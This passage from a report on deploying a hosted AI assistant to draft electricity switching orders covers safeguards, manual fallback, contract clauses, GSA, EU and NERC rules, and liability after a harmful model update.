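An on-site copy of a model that checks its licence online also needs a filter. The gateway can allow the licence check and block downloads of new settings, but if both use the same encrypted connection, it must decrypt the traffic to tell them apart. NCSC warns that any device that handles decrypted traffic is in a position of great trust. An attacker who took over the device could read or change everything that passed through it.

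A second data diode, pointing inwards, could bring finished drafts back into the control network automatically. NCSC advises against pairing diodes in this way when ordinary software on the trusted side has to process the incoming data, because a malicious draft could exploit a flaw in that software. Having the dispatcher enter each order by hand is slower and allows typing mistakes, but it leaves the assistant with no path to the breakers.

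### Limits on what the model can command

Some bad changes will get past the checks, so the utility should limit the harm any one of them can do. CISA judges that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. NCSC wants systems that monitor or analyse a plant to have no direct control over it.

The assistant can look up a breaker's position but has no password to open one. It fills in a form with a fixed field for each safety step, and a conventional program checks the form against the network diagram. This *rule checker* rejects an order that omits the earthing step or names a breaker on another line. The utility writes the rules, and the provider cannot change them. The software could require a second dispatcher's approval for any order that would cut off more than, say, 5,000 customers.

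Suppose the model makes a dangerous error in 1% of drafts, the checker catches 90% of these errors, and dispatchers catch 90% of the rest. With these invented figures, the share of drafts that become dangerous orders is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. At 40 drafts a day, that means one about every 250 days. If a bad update raised the model's error rate to 10%, a dangerous order would get through about every 25 days. The limits would give the utility some time to notice the change, but they would not make the update safe.

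The actual protection is probably weaker than this, because errors that get past the checker will often be ones that dispatchers also find hard to spot, and people who rarely see a mistake check less carefully. A draft can also follow every rule but isolate a healthy line because the assistant misread the alarms. The full list of alarms should therefore stay on the dispatcher's main screen, whatever explanation the assistant gives.

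AI models that control equipment need limits built into the equipment itself. A hospital that lets a model adjust an infusion pump could set a maximum rate in the pump's own controls, where the model cannot change it. A harmful update could then make the model set a poor rate within the permitted range, but not a rate above it.

### Working without the model

A provider may withdraw the model without warning, as Anthropic did in June 2026 on the US government's order. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, argues that organisations need a plan for such a shutdown. As a first step, the utility could set its software to display a notice that the assistant is unavailable and open a blank order form if no draft arrives within 20 seconds. Without a fixed time limit, dispatchers might waste minutes during a storm resending the same request.

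The utility must have enough people to do the work by hand. Suppose a dispatcher needs 8 minutes to check and issue an order with the assistant's help, and 20 minutes without it. A storm that requires 12 orders an hour creates 96 minutes of work each hour with the assistant, which two dispatchers can manage, and 240 minutes without it, which occupies four. If the utility has cut its night shift to two because of the assistant, it needs two more qualified people on call. If they cannot arrive in time, the two on shift need a list of which jobs can wait.

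NCSC asks operators whether they have a clear and tested procedure for working manually when a connection fails. It also recommends regularly testing plans for cutting off outside networks. CISA wants incident plans to cover how staff would bypass or replace a failed AI system.

The utility could hold a monthly drill in which a supervisor switches off the assistant during a quiet shift. Twice a year, dispatchers could work through a simulated storm on the training system. Each drill should simulate a different failure, such as a revoked key, an expired licence or a lost internet connection. The supervisor would record how long each order takes and which steps people forget. If the results get worse from one year to the next, dispatchers are losing the skill they would need if the assistant were really withdrawn.

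A second model can reduce the extra work, but only if the utility has already tested and approved it under change control. Connecting an untested model in the middle of a storm would create the risk that change control exists to prevent. Once approved, the second model could receive one in ten live batches in parallel with the first, about four a day, so staff would learn within a day or so if its account or access key had stopped working.

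The second model also needs a different host. Suppose each host is down 0.5% of the time, and each model is unavailable for another 0.5% for reasons of its own. With these invented figures, the utility would have no working model for:

- about 87 hours a year with one model;
- about 44 hours a year with two models on the same host;
- less than one hour a year with two models on separate hosts, if their failures are independent.

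A second model on the same host only halves the lost time, because every outage of the host stops both models, as would a suspended account. Separately named hosts may rent space in the same data centre, and models from different developers may fall under the same government's orders. Both models also depend on the utility's own gateway and internet line, which a storm can cut.

A small open-weight model on the utility's own servers avoids most of these shared weaknesses. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents SEA-IT, an alarm dashboard funded by the US Energy Department that runs an AI model on the operator's premises. NLR aims for a grid language model that can run on a laptop. A model of that size may explain a storm less well than a large hosted one, so the utility could restrict it to simpler jobs, such as grouping alarms, and leave the orders to dispatchers.

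When the main model returns, the utility should treat it as an update, even if its name is the same. Fable 5 came back from its suspension with a new classifier that flagged more harmless requests. The utility can keep the second model in service while its engineers repeat the task tests.

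## Contract terms and legal duties

Much of the utility's update gate depends on the provider's cooperation, including advance notice of changes and permission to run tests. A contract can require that cooperation. Some laws also impose duties on providers and operators, regardless of the contract's terms.

### What standard terms allow

A utility that opens an ordinary business account accepts the provider's standard terms. For hosted software, these typically let the provider change the service and suspend a customer over a security risk, a suspected breach or a legal order. They also tend to cap the provider's liability at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses such as lost revenue.

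Separate usage policies limit what customers may do with a model. OpenAI's policies, revised in October 2025, bar customers from automating high-stakes decisions about critical infrastructure without human review. The utility complies as long as dispatchers approve every order. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined ties its content policy to a particular model version, so a stricter policy would apply even to customers who had pinned an older snapshot.

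Business terms usually restrict training on customers' prompts, but suppliers want to use customer data in other ways. BSA, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, commented on a draft federal contract clause in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026). It asked the US government to let suppliers use data such as prompts and answers to develop and improve their products. It also asked for a definition of government data that excludes telemetry that does not identify the customer.

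Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms prohibit using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses on competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking. Together AI, a host, bans benchmarking outright. Cohere has the highest percentage score on Abraham and Bucknall's Scorecard, so a provider that publishes a lot about its models may still restrict outside tests.

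Providers sometimes enforce these terms. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a competing-product clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A utility that privately tests its own assistant faces much less risk than a rival developer. Publishing the results or sharing them with other utilities would be riskier, so the utility should get written permission before doing either.

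### The US government's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has written its own terms for language models. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and issued a final clause at the end of September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a policy that officials can use before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October.

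Standard terms cannot weaken the clause. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click. Will describes these provisions:

- The contractor must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the answers worse.
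- The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choice.
- The government may suspend its use of the model at any time.
- If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs stops at 25% of the affected order.

A notice under the seven-day rule can arrive after a change has already caused harm. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), counted the seven days from when the contractor identified the change. The utility's dispatchers could therefore receive 280 drafts from a worse model before they were notified, and more if the contractor was slow to identify the change.

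*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the June draft would also have required contractors to give 30 days' written notice of planned material changes, such as replacing a model. BSA objected that this could leave systems exposed to known security flaws for a month. But the draft handled emergencies separately, with immediate notice followed by a description of possible remedies or a rollback.

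BSA's practical objection is stronger. Providers change hosted services continuously, so writing individually to every customer about every change would be a heavy burden. BSA suggested using ordinary release notes instead. These could work for the utility if its software could read them automatically and each entry named the changed component. However, Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine providers publish a machine-readable change log.

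The June draft also required contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer old and new models side by side, for 30 days with a major version and 15 days with a minor one, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. The utility's full gate takes 24 days, so it would fit within the 30-day period but not the 15-day one. An update that a provider calls minor could still change a switching order, so the utility should ask for 30 days in both cases.

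The clause covers federal purchases, so a privately owned utility gets none of these rights automatically. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the clause's combination of notice, access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. Zava warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

### Clauses an operator can seek

The table lists what the utility could ask for.

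| Clause | What the utility would gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice by component | A dated notice of each change to the weights, instructions, filters, routing, document search or serving software | The provider may consider a harmful change too small to report |
| Frozen version | The tested model, instructions and settings for a fixed term | Known faults stay in service too |
| Consent before updates | Time to test a change before it affects live drafts | Hard to offer on servers that many customers share |
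| No hidden interventions | A notice with every answer the provider has weakened, blocked or rerouted | The utility can rarely detect a breach |
| Retention limits | Deletion of prompts and usage records after a set period | Courts can order the provider to keep them |
| Audit and testing rights | Permission to run private tests and inspect change records | The provider may recognise the tests or show incomplete records |
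| Continuity | Notice before withdrawal and help with moving to another model | A government order can take effect at once |
| Escrow of weights | A copy of the model if the provider fails or withdraws it | Leading developers are unlikely to agree |

The utility may not have a contract with the company that can keep these promises. It buys the assistant from a software firm, which buys access to another company's model. BSA told GSA that such firms can rarely impose a customer's requirements on the model's developer. BSA represents many of these firms and has an interest in lighter duties, but a small software company does have little influence over a large AI developer. The software firm can promise to freeze its own instructions and document search, and to forward the developer's notices within a day. For the other promises, the utility may need a separate agreement with the developer.

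A clause that freezes a model version should cover the filters and instructions as well as the model snapshot. A clause that requires the customer's consent to updates needs a deadline and an exception for emergencies, because a provider is unlikely to let one slow customer block a security fix for everyone. For example, the utility could have 30 days to test an ordinary change, while the provider could install an urgent fix immediately if it gave notice the same day and offered a way to reverse the fix.

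**Hidden interventions** are harder to cover. GSA's March draft required AI systems to report the steps between a question and its answer, including "model routing decisions with accompanying rationale". That requirement would have revealed a switch to a fallback model, but not necessarily a steering vector that weakened the chosen model's answers. The utility's clause should therefore cover any change the provider makes to an individual answer, whatever the method. An executive at the provider could sign a yearly statement of compliance, so that employees could report a breach.

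Retention clauses should cover usage records as well as the text of prompts. According to Wiley, GSA's final clause defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that show how it works or what it is doing. The utility could use a similar definition to cover the times and number of its requests. It should also exempt some evidence from deletion. The March draft required deletion, with written proof, at the end of a contract, but it also required contractors to preserve logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data.

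According to Letson and colleagues, the June draft let the government keep its test questions and methods secret. BSA argued that suppliers cannot build a product to meet an undisclosed standard, and asked for published tests, advance notice and a limit on how often tests are run. BSA's terms would make it easy for a provider to prepare for the tests. The utility could instead write a standard into the contract, such as a maximum share of drafts that omit a safety step, and keep the test cases private.

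With *escrow*, the provider deposits a copy of its weights and software with a neutral company, which releases it to the utility in defined circumstances, such as the provider's bankruptcy. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes in four-bit form, which fits on an ordinary drive, but running it requires several data-centre chips and engineers who know the software. The utility would still have to test the copy before using it. A government order against the model might also prohibit the escrow company from releasing the copy.

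Developers of leading models guard their weights closely. The June draft stated that contractors did not have to disclose weights to the government, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A mid-sized utility would be unlikely to get them either. Escrow is more realistic if the assistant uses an open-weight model, because the utility can download the weights itself and needs only the seller's instructions, add-ons and document search from the escrow company.

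Continuity clauses protect a utility best against the provider's commercial decisions. They could require the provider to give six months' notice before retiring a model, and forbid it to suspend the whole account when it could instead revoke a single stolen key. They cannot delay a lawful government order, including one under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. The provider could still promise to keep a second approved model available and to tell the utility immediately what it has stopped and why.

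### Three triggers for disclosure

Most of these clauses depend on what counts as a reportable change. GSA's final clause uses "material" without a numerical threshold, and Abraham and Bucknall criticise AI governance rules for similar vagueness. The European Commission's guidelines give a rough threshold for modified models, based on the computing power used to modify them, but this mainly concerns further training and would not cover a new filter or instruction.

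The researchers want regulators to respond differently to each of three triggers, which are changes in a model's ability, general behaviour and components. The utility could adapt these triggers for its contract.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty the researchers propose | Possible contract term for the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | A full new evaluation | The provider restores the old version if nine of 400 test drafts omit a required step |
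| Drift | Answers to a large set of fixed prompts move beyond a set threshold | Updated documentation | The provider explains a statistical alarm within two working days |
| Component | A change to instructions, filters, document search, routing, tools, computation limits or the way text becomes tokens | An entry in a log within a fixed time | The provider logs the change before it reaches the utility, or within 24 hours in an emergency |

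The utility can measure capability and drift with its own tests, but it depends on the provider to disclose most component changes. A contract that required notice only for component changes would produce too many notices about harmless edits, but if only capability and drift triggered notice, the utility's engineers would have to discover each change from its effects.

Abraham and Bucknall present their numerical thresholds as illustrations and do not settle which behaviours matter enough to measure. They expect companies to resist fixed thresholds, which raise costs and expose companies to audits. They reply that companies in aviation, medicines and medical devices already have to disclose changes and sometimes repeat their evaluations. Abraham and Bucknall do not claim that AI carries the same risks.

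The triggers would not remove contractual limits on testing, so the researchers also propose a legal *safe harbour* to protect people who benchmark models in good faith for research, audits or governance. Testers might have to publish their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial purpose. A profit-making utility that tested a product it had bought might not meet the non-commercial condition, so it would still need testing rights in its contract.

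### European law

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on testing, records, human oversight and cybersecurity for AI systems it classes as *high-risk*. These include systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, and in critical digital infrastructure. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus moved the date for such systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into regulated products, such as infusion pumps, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

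A European version of the utility's assistant might or might not be high-risk. The Act counts a component as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, and a draft order that omits an earthing step could kill a repair worker. But the Act exempts some systems that only prepare work for a human decision, provided they pose no significant risk to health or safety. The assistant's seller could claim this exemption because dispatchers approve every order. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

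The Act divides responsibility differently from most contracts. The main duties fall on the company that puts the finished system on the market under its own name, which may be the assistant's seller rather than the model's developer. The two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the seller needs to comply. This gives the seller a legal reason to demand notice of model changes, which it might not get through bargaining alone.

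A *substantial modification* is a change after sale that was unforeseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. It requires a new assessment. For critical infrastructure, the seller carries out this assessment itself, so it is also the first to decide whether its own update was substantial. Certain changes that the seller plans in advance may not count as substantial. An operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the seller's duties, so the utility should get legal advice before it rewrites the assistant's instructions or retrains the model.

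After sale, the seller must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. If the seller learns of an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, it must report the incident within two days. The operator must monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it and keep any logs the operator controls for at least six months. An operator that has reason to think the system endangers people must stop using it and inform the seller and the authorities.

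Most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A utility that installed its assistant in 2027 and then stopped updating it could therefore stay outside those rules for years. This gives utilities a reason to avoid useful updates. It also creates a risk that a provider's redesign will bring the assistant under the Act before the utility is prepared.

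The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. From 11 December 2027, they must also fix vulnerabilities without delay throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. They must usually provide security updates free and, where technically feasible, separately from updates that change what the product does.

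This last duty would help the utility apply a security fix to its client program without accepting a new way of drafting orders. The Act also makes automatic security updates the default for many products, but its introductory text excludes industrial settings where an automatic update could disrupt operations. The Act covers a hosted service only as part of a product that needs the service to work. The utility's client program could therefore bring the remote model under the Act, but a model the utility reached only through a general API might remain outside it.

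### Rules for North American grids

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and FERC approves them in the United States. Four of its CIP standards bear most directly on provider channels:

- CIP-005 requires utilities to know when a vendor has a remote connection to a covered system and to be able to cut it off.
- CIP-010 requires them to record a system's approved configuration, authorise changes to it, and check the source and integrity of new software where the vendor offers a way to do so. For the most important control systems, they must also test changes before putting them into service.
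- CIP-013 requires a plan for supply chain risks. When utilities buy covered systems, the plan must address vendors' notices of incidents and known vulnerabilities, the integrity of software and patches, and remote access.
- CIP-007 requires them to evaluate new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to apply a patch or write a plan to reduce the risk.

These requirements apply mainly to control systems of medium or high importance. Since 1 April 2026, CIP-003 has also required some controls on vendors' remote access to less important systems. New versions of the standards, revised to cover virtual machines, will follow in 2028.

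The assistant may not fall under these rules. NERC's definition covers equipment whose loss or misuse would harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes. The assistant is on the office network and has no access to breakers, so the utility could argue that the definition excludes it. However, the assistant's advice might still lead a dispatcher to open the wrong breaker within 15 minutes. The utility's argument would be much harder to make if it connected the assistant to its control system so that approved orders took effect at once. In either case, the alarms and network diagrams may need protection, because another standard covers sensitive information about control systems.

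Even for covered systems, the rules fit ordinary software better than AI models. The file checks in CIP-010 do not show how a model will behave, and the utility cannot run them on a hosted model's weights. CIP-013 does not require utilities to reopen existing contracts, and auditors do not judge the terms a utility obtained or whether the vendor kept to them. NERC can penalise the utility but has no power over the AI provider.

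CISA's December 2025 guidance addresses the problem more directly, although it is voluntary. CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to demand information from equipment vendors about the AI in their products, including where the software came from and how the vendor will use the operator's data. A utility can make these disclosures a condition of purchase, and can also ask for a way to switch off an AI feature without losing the rest of the product. The guidance also leaves people responsible for safe operation, so a utility could not easily excuse a dangerous command by blaming the model.

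### Where duties conflict

The clearest conflict is between patching quickly and testing changes first. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to release fixes without delay, while CIP-010 requires some utilities to test them before use. These duties fall on different companies, so both can comply, but the utility still has to manage the period between release and installation. CIP-007 allows up to 70 days in total, and the full update gate takes 24 days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the utility can write a plan to disconnect the affected program or switch the assistant off while engineers test the patch.

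The conflict is easier to manage when security fixes arrive separately from changes to model behaviour, so the utility's contract should require separate delivery even where the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply.

**Monitoring conflicts with confidentiality.** The AI Act requires the seller of a high-risk system to gather data on its performance after sale. Short retention limits in a contract, or an isolated deployment, may prevent the seller from receiving that data. Letson and colleagues list technical controls in the June draft of GSA's clause that would have prevented the contractor's staff from viewing government data in normal operation. Those controls would also have stopped staff from reading a suspicious conversation to check whether someone was misusing the model. The utility could send the seller monthly totals of faults and rejected drafts, and agree to share the full text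 of a dangerous draft after removing names and locations.

Deletion terms can also conflict with record-keeping duties. The utility may want the provider to delete its alarm records after 30 days, but for a high-risk system the utility has to keep logs for at least six months. It can do both by storing the full record itself. The provider will then have little evidence if a fault is discovered later, so the contract should let the provider request copies.

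CIP-005 requires utilities to be able to end a vendor's remote session, but an AI assistant that checks its licence online may stop working when the utility cuts the link. The contract could require the software to run for 90 days without a licence check. The utility could then cut the link after a break-in at the provider without immediately losing the assistant.

### Who pays when an update causes harm

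Suppose the provider adds an instruction to shorten answers, and the assistant then omits the earthing step from an order. A tired dispatcher approves the order, and the mistake badly injures a repair worker and blacks out a district.

Much of what the utility can recover from its supplier depends on their contract. If the utility pays $600,000 a year and the blackout costs it $15 million, a liability cap of one year's fees would limit recovery to 4% of the loss. Exclusions for indirect losses could reduce that further. GSA's 25% limit concerns the cost of removing a system after a contract ends, so it isn't a suitable model here. The utility could ask for a higher cap when the provider makes an undisclosed change, which would give the provider a reason to disclose. Providers will probably resist, since a single instruction can affect thousands of customers.

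That cap does not bind the injured worker. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence for injuries that a defect causes. This covers defects introduced by updates the manufacturer controls, and failure to supply updates needed for safety. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract. But only individuals can claim, and not for damage to property used solely for business, so the utility could not recover the cost of a burnt transformer under the directive.

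American law is less uniform. State courts differ on whether software counts as a product. Injured employees usually receive workers' compensation instead of suing their employer, but they may still be able to sue the company that supplied the assistant. The regulator would turn first to the utility, which must run its network safely no matter who wrote the draft.

The provider's natural defence is that a trained dispatcher reviewed and approved the order. This defence has some force, because the utility bought the assistant on the understanding that a person would check its drafts. The utility could reply that the model it tested included the earthing step, and that nobody told it about the change. A court might hold the provider, the utility and the firm that sold the assistant responsible.

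The outcome would depend heavily on records. The EU directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses, but a claimant still needs to know what to ask for. The utility should keep each draft with its version identifier, the provider's notices, its own test results and the dispatcher's corrections. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period is too short, since an injured worker may have years to bring a claim.
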